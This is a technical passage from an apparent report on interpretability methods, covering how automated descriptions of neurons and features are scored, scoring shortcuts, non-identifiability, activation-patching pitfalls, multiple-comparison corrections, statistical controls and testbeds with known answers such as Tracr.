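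They also had to choose the texts for scoring. Neurons fire rarely, so a random sample may contain hardly any activations. They therefore mixed excerpts that activate the neuron strongly with excerpts chosen at random, a method called top-and-random sampling.

### Cheaper descriptions and a comparison with people

Delphi, a later system from the research group EleutherAI, cut the cost of the procedure about 150-fold by using open models and simpler questions, according to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026). In detection scoring, the model uses a description to predict whether the feature fires on a given text. In fuzzing, it predicts whether the description fits the tokens marked in the text.

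In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) at the research lab Transluce described all 458,752 neurons in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. They describe each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. For each sign, an explainer writes 25 candidate descriptions, a simulator scores them, and they keep the highest-scoring one. At their estimate of $0.046 per neuron, the whole set would cost about $21,000.

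Having several candidate descriptions helps because their scores can differ widely. One neuron fires on word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB". A description that listed these fragments scored 0.86, while four other candidates, which mentioned technical terms, capital letters or stability, scored between 0.01 and 0.28.

The automated descriptions scored 0.61 on average, compared with 0.55 for descriptions written by people, but the scoring may have favored the automated ones. Choi and colleagues had trained the simulator that produced the scores on descriptions from their own explainer, so it may work better with that explainer's phrasing. The automated descriptions had also been chosen for their high scores from that simulator. The comparison shows that an inexpensive system can match people on this measure, not that it explains neurons better than they do. That is still useful when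 there are hundreds of thousands of neurons to describe.

### Agents that revise their descriptions

Agents can also test a description and revise it when it fails. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) presents a system that writes 12 prompts that should activate a feature and 12 matched prompts that should not. The system runs them through the model, scores the description on seven measures, and revises it to improve the lowest scores.

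The original description of one feature was about expressions of knowledge in technology and troubleshooting, but the agent found that informal French was the main cause of the feature's activations. For another feature, a description about computer code and one about medical research remained equally competitive, so the agent flagged the feature as polysemantic instead of choosing one.

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report that a revised description scored highest for 64 percent of features with GPT-4o mini as the agent, 79 percent with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83 percent with Claude 4 Sonnet. These figures are less impressive than they seem, because each original was compared with up to four revisions. If all five descriptions were equally good, one of the revisions would score highest 80 percent of the time by chance. The French example is better evidence that revision helps. A fairer test would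 compare the original with only the final revision, on new prompts.

*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses agents to split a neuron's behaviour into several meanings and then refine a description of each. Refinement raised the correlation with real activations by about 0.05 to 0.10. The agents found an average of about five meanings per neuron in Llama 3.1 8B and a little over two in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-4B. These counts seem to conflict with Cammarata's estimate that about 90 percent of neuron poles in a larger Qwen model have one main function. But Liu and colleagues designed the first agent to keep every plausible cue, so the number of meanings depends partly on that choice.

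### How a description that is too broad gets a high score

Suppose, for simplicity, that a dimension is either on or off, and that it fires on 20 of 1,000 texts, exactly the ones about weddings. Ten of these describe church weddings. Another 80 texts are about other celebrations, such as birthdays. A description's recall is the share of the texts the dimension fires on that the description covers. Its precision is the share of the texts it covers that the dimension fires on. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, so it is low if either is low.

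| Description | Texts covered | Recall | Precision | Accuracy | F1 | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weddings | 20 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Church weddings | 10 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Celebrations | 100 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.92 | 0.33 | 0.43 |

The description "Celebrations" has perfect recall even though four out of five texts it covers don't activate the dimension. Precision, F1 and correlation all show the problem, but accuracy barely does, because most of the 1,000 texts are not about celebrations and don't activate the dimension.

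Correlation can reveal that the description "celebrations" is too broad only if the sample includes celebrations that don't activate the dimension. Suppose we score the description on the five texts that activate the dimension most and five random ones. Each random text has an 8 percent chance of being about such a celebration, so there is a 66 percent chance (0.92⁵) that none of them is and the description gets a perfect score.

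The three-set test can also fail to detect that a description is too broad. If raising the dimension produces wedding stories and the other two sets are about football and cooking, the judge can pick the right set as easily from "celebrations" as from "weddings".

To test a description, researchers can look for texts that it covers and check whether they make the dimension fire. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, did this for 300 of the GPT-2 XL neurons whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8. Only 0.6 percent of the model's neurons had descriptions that scored this high. They had a model write sentences containing words that fitted each description. They also collected text on which each neuron fired and checked whether the description covered it.

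The average precision was 0.64 and the average recall was 0.50, so a high simulation score did not guarantee an accurate description. For example, a neuron described as firing on days of the week fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also fired on "Philadelphia". Among these 300 neurons, the original simulation scores had almost no correlation with the F1 scores (−0.1), perhaps partly because the simulation scores varied so little, all lying between 0.8 and 1.

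Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons affected how the model used the concepts in their descriptions. For a neuron supposedly about years, they could run the prompt "The year after 2023 is" but replace the neuron's activation with its value from a prompt containing a different year. If the neuron carried the year, the answer should change to match the other year. They found no evidence that the tested neurons had this kind of effect. A single neuron may have too little influence on such answers, but either way, its description would not have told an experimenter what editing it does.

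### Sanity checks for the scores

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses these two kinds of error to test the scoring measures themselves. Both tests start with the correct labels for a neuron, which mark the inputs that contain its concept. The missing-labels test removes half of those labels at random, imitating a description that is too narrow. The extra-labels test adds false labels until there are twice as many, imitating a description that is too broad. A sensible measure should give a lower score in both cases.

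Oikarinen and colleagues ran the tests on real neurons from image and language models and on simulated neurons that matched a concept perfectly. A measure passed if its score fell for more than 90 percent of neurons in every test. Of the 18 measures, only five passed:

- correlation
- cosine similarity
- F1
- intersection over union, which divides the inputs that both fire and match by those that do either
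- AUPRC, which summarizes precision and recall over all possible thresholds

Recall never fell when extra labels were added, and precision fell for only 46 percent of real neurons when labels were missing. Correlation passed easily on a uniform sample, but with top-and-random sampling it fell for only 60 percent of real neurons in the extra-labels test. Top-and-random sampling draws half of the inputs from those that activate the neuron most, which makes correlation behave more like recall.

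Tests that have a model write new texts from the description can miss that the description is too narrow. If the description is "church weddings", the model writes about church weddings and the dimension fires, but the test doesn't cover weddings in town halls, where the dimension also fires. In their input-side test, Gur-Arieh and colleagues have a model write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. A description passes if the first group has the higher average activation, so one that is too narrow can easily pass. Even a meaningless description should pass about half the time.

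The tests set a minimum standard. Cosine similarity passes but is very sensitive to a neuron's average activation. The sample matters as much as the formula, and *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) concludes that choices in the scoring pipeline cause most of the variation in scores. For a single dimension, it is therefore worth repeating both the description and the scoring with new samples before trusting a small difference in scores.

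### Scoring without reading the description

A score can also be high because the test contains clues to the answers. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) looked for such shortcuts in public scoring data, including fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia. These tests mark tokens both in texts where a feature fires and in texts where it does not. Because the software uses different rules for the two, the texts where the feature fires have 1.9 marks on average and the others have 3.6.

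Chen wrote a rule that only counts the marks. Given the number of marks used in the non-firing texts, the rule reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for language models given the descriptions and 0.5 for guessing. On 500 new features, a version of the rule that was not given that number in advance reached 0.902, compared with 0.844 for the language models.

Other datasets have different shortcuts. Neuronpedia stores many examples as 17-token excerpts centred on the strongest activation, which falls on the ninth token in 91 percent of cases. Always predicting a high activation on the ninth token gives a correlation of 0.73 without using any description. In OpenAI's 2023 data, the five most activating excerpts come first in the file. Predicting high activation throughout those five gives a correlation of 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulator.

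But the scorers may not have used these shortcuts. GPT-4 never saw the order of OpenAI's file. When Chen rebuilt the fuzzing tests so that the marks no longer revealed the answer, the counting rule fell to chance, while the score of Llama 3.1 70B barely changed. Chen did not find that published rankings of features or autoencoders were wrong. But a score of 0.84 means little if a rule that ignores the description can get 0.97.

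A useful control is to give the scorer the wrong description. Chen cut new excerpts at random positions, so the strongest activation could be anywhere in them, and had Llama 3.1 8B predict the activations. The average correlation was 0.194 with the right descriptions and 0.019 with shuffled ones. The model was therefore using the descriptions, even though its score was low.

Chen recommends reporting the best score that a rule can get without the description, cutting excerpts at random positions, and choosing marks in the same way for both kinds of text. Chen also recommends reporting how well a description predicts differences between tokens within an excerpt, since a good overall score may come mostly from telling whole excerpts apart. The same precautions apply to samples from an altered model. If they are longer or more repetitive than other samples, a judge can pick them out without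 using the description.

### When descriptions serve as the answer key

Language models often both write the descriptions and grade them. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, call this a self-referential loop, because there is no known correct description to check them against. They have three models describe each feature, compare the descriptions and their scores on three measures, and direct human experts to the cases most worth reviewing.

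Agreement between models is only weak evidence, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, because the models may share the same biases. In the Transluce example, two of the five candidate descriptions had the neuron firing on technical terms and only one mentioned the letters "ab", so a vote would have favoured a wrong answer.

The loop is harder to see when one method's descriptions are used as the correct answers for another. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B to describe the original model's autoencoder features. They used Neuronpedia's labels as the correct answers, but those labels are themselves automated descriptions of the texts that activate each feature. A judge model rated how closely the trained model's descriptions of new features matched the labels, and the ratings averaged 76 out of 100.

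That figure measures agreement with Neuronpedia's labels, so a description that corrects a wrong label scores lower than one that repeats the mistake. This is a practical problem, because when a simulator used the descriptions to predict activations, the trained model's descriptions scored 45.1 and the reference labels scored 43.3. Li and colleagues attribute this to noise in the labels.

Their explanation is plausible, since training on many noisy labels can average out some of the errors. But they had also trained the simulator on Neuronpedia labels, so the trained model may instead, or also, have learned a style of description that suits the simulator. Checking the descriptions against new activations, using a simulator not trained on Neuronpedia labels, would help separate the two explanations.

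Another part of the same work avoids the problem by using measured results as the correct answers. Li and colleagues ran a model on prompts such as "Paris is the capital of", replaced some of its activations with those from "Rome is the capital of", and recorded whether and how its answer changed. They then trained models to predict these results. Qwen3-8B predicted 5 percent of its own results exactly before training and 64 percent after. Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the same task, predicted 54 percent of Qwen's results correctly.

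These answers come from running the altered model, so a wrong label cannot affect them. A claim about a single dimension can also be stated as a prediction about the altered model's output. For example, a researcher could predict that raising coordinate 300 by four standard deviations doubles the share of continuations that mention a wedding. Anyone with the weights can check that prediction, which leaves less room for argument than saying that coordinate 300 "stands for weddings".

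## Why the correct answer is often unknown, and which controls help

Experimenters have no list of correct meanings against which to check a claim about a dimension. Nobody labelled the 4,096 coordinates of the residual stream in Llama 3.1 8B. Training adjusted the model only to predict the next token well, so any other internal numbers that produced the same predictions would have worked equally well.

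Readers still usually find a theme. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that people who look at the texts that most activate a direction find plausible explanations for it, even when the direction was chosen arbitrarily. In one experiment it cites, readers gave the same directions in BERT, an older language model, very different meanings depending on which collection of texts the examples came from. Watkins's definition prompts produced themes even with no vector present.

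### Four ways to be wrong

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The analysis had tested many places without correcting for how many would look responsive by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses "dead salmon" to mean any case in which a full analysis returns an explanation for a system known to lack the relevant mechanism. In one example, a BERT model with random weights read 300 sentences from film reviews. Some of its activations correlated with whether the review was positive (p < 0.05), and a simple classifier trained on the activations did better than guessing. Correcting for the number of tests easily removes these correlations, but other failures survive such corrections, and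 the paper sorts them into four kinds. These could arise, for example, when an experimenter raises coordinate 300, reads some samples, and concludes that it stands for weddings.

- The figures may be off by chance, which is estimation error. If 4 of 50 altered continuations mention a wedding and 1 of 50 unaltered ones does, a gap at least that large would appear more than a third of the time even if the coordinate had no effect.
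- The experimenter may be choosing from a poor class of explanations. If the coordinate promotes wedding words after people's names and suppresses them after place names, no label that consists of a single topic will predict the samples well.
- Several explanations may fit equally well. Every wedding in the samples is also a family gathering and a formal occasion, so all three labels suit them.
- The experimenter may have measured something other than what is claimed. If coordinate 300 is high in texts about weddings, that shows what one can read from it, but not that the model uses it to write about weddings.

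Larger samples reduce only estimation error. A few continuations of a prompt about a funeral might show whether "weddings" or "formal occasions" is the better label, but a million more wedding stories would not, because they fit both labels.

### Why several answers can fit

Statisticians call a problem non-identifiable when the available evidence cannot single out one explanation. The best-known proof of this kind in machine learning is in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018). The paper studies methods meant to learn, from unlabelled images, a separate number for each factor behind them, such as an object's size or position, and proves that no such method can work for arbitrary data.

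A small example shows why. A program draws rectangles from two independent numbers. One, a, is how far the width lies above or below its average, and the other, b, is the same for the height. Both follow the same bell curve centred on zero. Define two new numbers:

s = (a + b)/√2 and t = (a − b)/√2

Here s describes the rectangle's size and t its elongation. They are also independent and follow the same bell curve, so a second program could pick s and t at random, convert them to a width and a height, and produce the same pictures equally often. The true factors are width and height in the first program, but size and elongation in the second. A method given only the pictures must return the same answer for both programs, so it is wrong about at least one of them.

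Bell curves make the example easy because rotating them changes nothing, but the theorem covers any independent factors with a smooth enough distribution, and for each such distribution there are infinitely many mixtures. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) stresses that unlimited data would not help. A method could still succeed if real data has structure that favours one set of factors and the method has a built-in preference, or inductive bias, that happens to match that structure.

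Locatello and colleagues tested whether existing methods happen to find the true factors behind the data. They trained more than 12,000 models on seven image data sets with known factors, using six methods and 50 random seeds for every setting. The seed and the settings affected the results more than the choice of method. Some models were good, but the researchers saw no way to identify them without the labels.

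The theorem does not apply directly to someone who has a model's weights, because that person can change a number and watch the result, whereas the image methods use only observations. Changing numbers can show that raising coordinate 300 makes rectangles wider. It can't show that width is a more natural factor than size, because moving along the diagonal would control size just as cleanly. Preferring the stored axes requires another reason, such as a bias in training. Results from de Varda and colleagues suggest that such a bias exists but is small.

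### When removing a dimension changes nothing

Redundancy causes another kind of ambiguity. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. An input X is either 0 or 1. Two internal units, A and B, each copy it, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1. Setting either unit to zero doesn't change the output, because the other still carries the value of X. A researcher who removed only one unit at a time would conclude that neither matters, although removing both makes the output 0 whatever X is.

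Either unit A or unit B alone is enough to reproduce the network's behaviour, so a researcher looking for the smallest part that does this has two answers. Preferring the simpler explanation does not help the researcher choose between them, because swapping the two units leaves the network unchanged.

When X is 0, setting A to 1 turns the output to 1, which rules out the explanation "only B matters". Doing the same with B rules out "only A matters". Adding experiments can only shrink the set of explanations that fit perfectly, so it helps to both zero a coordinate and raise it. Here we knew in advance which changes would separate the explanations, but in a language model we don't, and the backup may work only in some contexts. Researchers have removed seemingly important components from real models and seen later parts compensate, which they call the hydra effect.

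### Waking a pathway the model does not use

A particular risk of raising a dimension is that the change can work through a route the model never uses on its own. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) demonstrates this for activation patching, which copies an activation, or its component along one direction, from a run on one input into a run on another.

Their toy network turns an input x into three hidden numbers and adds them up with fixed weights:

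h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

The output always equals the input, and h₃ alone produces it. Changing h₁ has no effect on the output. A nonzero h₂ would affect the output, but h₂ is always 0, so it is dormant.

If we run the network on x = 1 and patch in the component along the diagonal between h₁ and h₂ from a run on x = 5, the hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5, the same as for an input of 5. This happens because the patch carries the difference in h₁ between the two runs into h₂, which affects the output. The unpatched network has no such connection between h₁ and h₂, but an experimenter would conclude from the result that the diagonal carries the input.

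Patching h₁ or h₂ alone with values from another run has no effect here, so patching stored coordinates would have given the right answer. But adding 2 to h₂ raises the output by 4. The experiment this report describes, adding α to a single coordinate, can therefore activate a dormant pathway without involving a second direction. Comparing α with the coordinate's values on ordinary text is a partial safeguard, because a large change to a coordinate that hardly ever varies is suspect.

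Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. In one prompt, Mary and John go to a store, and the text stops just before naming the person to whom John gives a bottle of milk. The model's logit for "Mary" as the next word is about 3.5 higher than its logit for "John", or odds of 33 to 1. They patched in activations from prompts with the two names in the opposite order and measured how much of this lead disappeared.

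| What they patched | Share of the lead that disappeared |
|---|---|
| All hidden numbers of one MLP | −8% |
| One learned direction in that MLP | 46.7% |
| The same direction without the part that cannot reach the MLP's output | 13.5% |
| The whole residual stream at that layer | 123.6% |
| One learned direction in the stream | 140.7% |
| One direction in the stream computed from gradients | 111.5% |

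Patching the entire MLP slightly strengthened the correct answer, but patching one learned direction inside it removed almost half of that answer's lead. The MLP turns 3,072 hidden numbers into 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 of its hidden dimensions, like h₁, have no effect on anything later. When Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the learned direction that lay in those dimensions, it lost most of its effect. The direction learned in the residual stream lost little in the same test, and they consider the stream less prone to this problem.

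Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They apply the removal test to h₃, which both sides accept as genuine. After they remove the part of that direction that cannot affect the output, patching gives 1.8 instead of 5, so a correct answer seems to fail the test.

This calculation depends on leaving the remaining piece at its shortened length. If we rescale it to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues did in their code, the output returns to 5. But the misleading diagonal also passes the test, because every direction leaves the same remainder in a network with a single output, so the toy network is too small to show whether the test works.

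Their other objections are stronger. They argue that activations naturally vary in dimensions that later layers ignore, so a faithful direction will usually include some of them. They also note that patching the learned MLP direction changed GPT-2's answer in at most 4.2 percent of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues reply in effect that removing nearly half the lead is a lot for one component, even if the answer rarely flips. Removing 46.7 percent of a 3.5-logit lead still leaves odds of about 6 to 1 for "Mary".

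The dispute is partly about the purpose of the experiment. Activating a dormant pathway shows what the network can do when someone intervenes on it. This result is misleading only if the goal is to learn how the network normally arrives at its answer.

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) gives a way to tell when a patch has done more than the network would. It proves that the effects of patching an activation's perpendicular parts add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of patching the whole activation. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if other parts move the output in the opposite direction. In the toy network, the effects add up exactly. Patching the diagonal moves the output by 4, patching h₃ moves it by 4, and patching the direction perpendicular to both moves it by −4. The total is 4, the same as the effect of patching all three hidden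 numbers together.

Tanyel and Ayvaz trace most of these excesses to how researchers choose the part to patch. When they trained a direction in Qwen2.5-0.5B to make the patched model give the other answer, patching it moved the output three times as far as replacing the entire input. Most of the excess disappeared when they kept the method but trained directions to match the effect of the full replacement. The GPT-2 figures fit this account, since the learned direction in the stream, which was trained for its effect, exceeded the whole stream, while the direction computed from gradients did not.

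An experimenter who tries 4,096 stored coordinates and reports the most powerful one is selecting for effect, even though nobody trained those coordinates to have one. Patching in the whole residual stream vector from the same source text gives a reference that involves no selection. If a single coordinate seems to have a larger effect than the whole vector, that result needs explaining.

### How many false themes to expect

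Searching many coordinates also creates the multiple-comparisons problem that made a dead salmon appear to respond in an fMRI study. Suppose an experimenter raises each of the 4,096 coordinates in one layer and counts how often 20 themes, such as weddings, weather and money, appear in the samples. This requires 4,096 × 20 = 81,920 tests. If no coordinate has any effect and the experimenter accepts every result with p < 0.05, about 4,096 tests will give false positives, an average of one per coordinate. If the themes were independent, about 64 percent of the coordinates would appear to affect at least one theme.

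The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. Here it becomes 0.05/81,920, or about 0.0000006. Fewer results pass by chance, but real effects need much larger samples to pass as well. The number of continuations needed in each condition is roughly

n = (z + 0.84)² · [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (q − p)²

where p and q are the shares of continuations that mention the theme without and with the change. The value 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. The value of z depends on the threshold and is 1.96 for 0.05 and 4.99 for the corrected one.

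| Share mentioning the theme | Continuations per condition, uncorrected | After Bonferroni correction |
|---|---|---|
| 2% rises to 3% | 3,800 | 16,500 |
| 2% rises to 4% | 1,100 | 4,900 |
| 2% rises to 10% | 130 | 580 |

Testing every coordinate in a single layer for a doubling from 2 to 4 percent would take about 20 million altered continuations. Screening the coordinates by their effects on the logits, then testing only the ten most promising pairs of coordinate and theme, requires far fewer. Each pair needs about 1,900 altered continuations at a significance threshold of 0.005. These samples must be new because the old ones were used to choose the pairs. For a survey of a whole layer, the Benjamini–Hochberg correction may suit better, since it limits the expected share of false results among those reported rather than aiming to exclude them all.

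These figures assume independent samples, but continuations of the same prompt are not independent. If an experimenter takes 22 continuations from each of 50 prompts, and continuations of one prompt have a correlation of 0.05 in whether they mention weddings, the 1,100 samples carry about as much information as 540 independent ones. Using more prompts with fewer continuations each is nearly always better.

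*Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) shows how correcting for multiple comparisons can change a conclusion. The experiment steered an OLMo model toward and away from a category called SOCIAL, using 100 matched random seeds, four conditions and six strengths, for 2,400 outputs. At strength 4, the effects in both directions looked significant when considered individually. After a Holm correction, which is slightly less strict than Bonferroni's, both p-values were 0.0549, just over the 0.05 threshold. At strengths 16 and 32, the effects in both directions were clearly significant after correction.

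### What each control rules out

Statistical corrections deal with chance. The other three failures need comparisons, and the table lists the most useful ones for an experiment on a single coordinate.

| Control | Mistaken conclusion it guards against | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions, matched for size or total effect | Crediting the coordinate with what any equally strong push would do | Whether the label is right |
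| Randomly rotated axes | Treating stored axes as special when any axes would do | Whether the model uses the coordinate |
| Randomized weights | Crediting training with what the tokens or the architecture supply | Which of several labels fits best |
| Blind labelling | Finding the theme one hoped for | Whether the theme holds elsewhere |
| Held-out prompts | Mistaking a theme of the prompts for one of the coordinate | Whether a broader or narrower label fits as well |
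| Predictions written down beforehand | Fitting the label to the samples afterwards | Situations nobody thought to test |
| Other training seeds and models | Generalizing from an accident of one training run | Whether the label is right for this model |

Random directions are often less neutral than people expect. In the SOCIAL experiment, pushing along a random direction lowered the measure by 6.6 percentage points at strength 16 and 7.8 points at strength 32. The chosen direction raised it 23.7 points above the random condition at strength 16, but a weaker candidate's whole effect might have come from the size of the push. *Steering the Language Axis* found that random directions of matched length pushed some of the larger Qwen models noticeably toward English. A researcher testing a supposed "English" coordinate in such a model would see English appear whether or not the label was right.

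One random direction is also too few. If B random directions serve as the comparison, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of random directions that do at least as well) / (B + 1)

The smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, with 20 random directions, and 0.5 with only one. *DV-Lens* (2026) reports that edits to chosen columns of a model's weight matrices succeeded in 30.8 percent of cases on average, compared with 3.1 percent for random columns of nearly the same length. The gap is convincingly large, but each edit had only one random counterpart, so the experiment could not measure how much the random results vary. For a stored coordinate, I would take some of the comparisons from other stored coordinates with a similar spread, because random directions mix all the coordinates and never isolate an outlier.

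Unlike a comparison with random directions, a comparison with rotated axes tests whether the stored coordinates as a group deserve more attention than any other set of axes. De Varda and colleagues strengthened this control by rotating the axes gradually. The match with other models and with brain scans fell as the rotation increased, on average and in most of the models. A steady decline is harder to attribute to one unlucky rotation than a drop in a single before-and-after comparison.

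### Explanations for models that have learned nothing

Randomizing a model's weights is the most direct test for dead salmons, and some popular methods fail it. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same average and spread. A language model then described 100 features from each autoencoder, and the researchers scored the descriptions by the fuzzing method explained earlier.

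In many settings, especially in the larger models, descriptions of features from the random copies scored about as well as those from the trained models. Scores fell to near chance only when Heap and colleagues gave each token a new random embedding every time it occurred.

That last result suggests that the apparent meaning comes from the input words themselves. Even in a random network, the word "wedding" starts from the same vector each time, and the layers pass on a scrambled but recognizable version of it. An autoencoder can therefore find a feature that fires on "wedding", and the description "fires on the word 'wedding'" is accurate. Features in the random copies tended to fire on one or a few tokens at every depth, while those in the trained models became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. The usual score does not capture this difference, so a high score for a description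 such as "the word 'wedding'" is poor evidence that the feature came from training. A feature that fires on weddings described without the word would be harder to get from random weights.

Simple classifiers raise the same doubt. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, classifiers that read sentiment from BERT's layers beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer, but no layer did significantly better than 100 randomized copies of BERT. The result for geography was more favourable. The embeddings of place names in Pythia-160M already accounted for about 45 percent of the variation in latitude and longitude. Random layers on top of them lowered that figure to about 38 percent, while the trained layers raised it slightly. The trained layers do seem to add some information about where places are, though much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

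Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomized the autoencoder rather than the language model. They fixed some of its parts at random values, or kept its directions close to their random starting points, and trained the rest. On activations from Gemma-2-2B, these restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for editing facts, while fully trained ones scored 0.90 and 0.72.

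The result for the version with directions kept near their starting points is slightly less damning than it sounds, because that version could still learn a good deal. Each direction could turn by up to 37 degrees, enough to reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a concept it was originally unrelated to. Even so, the unrestricted autoencoder's scores barely differ from this version's, so they are not proof that it found the model's own features. In tests on artificial data with known features planted in it, most types of autoencoder recovered few of those features.

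When the evidence is sampled text, a model with randomized weights is a poor control because it writes gibberish, so any coordinate of a working model would look meaningful by comparison. Random directions and rotated axes inside the intact model are much fairer controls.

### Blind labels and written predictions

Blind labelling checks whether a reader would find a theme in any set of samples. Someone prepares ten sets of samples from altered coordinates and ten from random directions of equal effect, shuffles them, and asks a reader to name a theme for each set or answer "none". If the reader names a theme for nine of the ten random sets, then a theme named for coordinate 300 is no evidence that the coordinate has one. A second reader can test the ten coordinate labels by using each one to pick new samples of that coordinate out of five sets. Guessing would give two correct answers on average,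 and six or more less than 1 percent of the time.

The new samples should come from new prompts. If every prompt was the opening of a family story, weddings were likely to appear anyway, and a coordinate that makes the text more dramatic could easily be mistaken for one that specifically adds weddings. Prompts about cooking, tax law and football would help distinguish the two.

Sharkey and colleagues regret that researchers in this field have often treated hypotheses as conclusions. Their basic test of a hypothesis is whether it makes good predictions about the network. Predictions are most informative where rival labels disagree. For example, the labels "weddings" and "formal occasions" both predict that raising the coordinate will produce more mentions of brides, but only "formal occasions" predicts more eulogies after a prompt about a funeral, so a funeral prompt can help distinguish them.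 An experimenter can also predict that lowering the coordinate will make mentions of weddings rarer, or that a particular odd prompt will make the model mention a wedding where none belongs. Sharkey and colleagues list predicting and explaining such unusual failures among the ways to test a description.

To repeat the work on a model trained from another seed, the researcher has to search that model for a coordinate that behaves similarly, and this coordinate has to match the original more closely than any of the rotated axes do. Failing to find one does not refute the label, because the second model may have spread the same information over many coordinates.

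### Whether useful control is enough

One reply is that a correct answer is unnecessary, since engineers rely on many models that are not uniquely true. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes this pragmatic view, treating an explanation as a simplified model of the network, to be judged by how well it predicts and controls behaviour for a stated purpose. On this view, if "weddings" and "formal occasions" lead to the same predictions for every prompt someone cares about, choosing between them is a matter of convenience.

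Testing whether a coordinate is useful seems right as far as it goes, and it avoids the question of whether the coordinate "really" means anything, but it needs controls too. In *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026) steered four models toward 11 behaviours, such as step-by-step reasoning and translation. One of the directions they tried was the first coordinate of the residual stream in every layer (they call it a single neuron), which nobody had chosen for any of these tasks.

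| Direction | Success with a fixed strength | Success with a learned strength |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to detect the concept | 51–74% | 59–88% |
| Random | 23–36% | 47–72% |
| First stored coordinate | 19–31% | 48–67% |

The ranges cover the four models. Pushing the arbitrary first coordinate by a fixed amount rarely worked. When a small trained formula recalculated the strength at every token and layer, the same coordinate controlled many of the behaviours fairly well, and coordinates 10, 100 and 1,000 worked about as well. The first coordinate can't plausibly stand for both step-by-step reasoning and translation. Most of the information about the task must be in the formula's learned weights, of which there is one for every coordinate of the stream in every layer, or over 130,000 for Llama 3.1 8B.

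The same coordinate also appeared to detect concepts. At its best layer, its value distinguished texts with a concept from texts without it 87 to 92 percent of the time on average, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Averaged over all layers, the figure was 64 to 69 percent. Picking the best layer explains some of the difference, and the example texts for a concept probably differ from the others in so many ways that almost any number computed from them differs too. Someone who saw only the best-layer figure and the steering results would seem to have excellent evidence, from both reading and changing the coordinate, for a meaning it does not have.

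Control is enough for someone who only wants to change a model's output, so anyone who wants more wedding stories can use whatever number produces them. An auditor who wants to know what the model will do on untried prompts needs more than that, because explanations that predict the same behavior on all the samples so far may predict different behavior on new prompts.

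## Tests on models whose answer is known

When nobody knows what a dimension stands for, researchers can test their methods on models where they already know the answer. They put a known circuit, concept or habit into a model and check whether a method can find it without being given the answer. Researchers know the answer least exactly when what they planted most closely resembles the result of ordinary training.

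### Programs turned into transformers

Tracr, a compiler that researchers at DeepMind released in 2023, produces the models whose answers are known most exactly. It turns a short program into the weights of a transformer that runs it, without any training. Each variable in the program gets its own coordinates in the residual stream, so the experimenter knows what every coordinate stands for.

One such program computes, at each position, what fraction of the letters so far are "x". For the input "x a c x", the outputs are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. An MLP writes 1 to one coordinate wherever the letter is "x" and 0 elsewhere, and an attention block then averages that coordinate over the positions so far. If an experimenter sets the coordinate to 1 at the letter "a", the outputs become 1, 1, 2/3 and 3/4. A single-dimension method passes if it labels the coordinate "the letter is x" and these numbers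 follow from that label. Editing the coordinate that holds the finished fraction changes the output at only one position, so the two coordinates are easy to tell apart.

Models compiled with Tracr are about as favourable a test as a single-coordinate method can get, because the compiler aligns the program's variables with the coordinate axes of the residual stream. Tracr leaves out normalization, so anyone can make the test harder by randomly rotating the stream without changing the model's outputs. Each coordinate then generally mixes several variables, so a method that still gives every coordinate a neat label has failed.

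Compiled weights also look very different from trained ones. InterpBench, a 2024 collection of small transformers, narrows this gap by training each network to follow a known circuit. During training, the researchers run the network on two inputs and copy one component's activation from the second run into the first. They penalize the network if its output doesn't change as the circuit's would after the same swap. They also penalize it if components outside the circuit affect the output.

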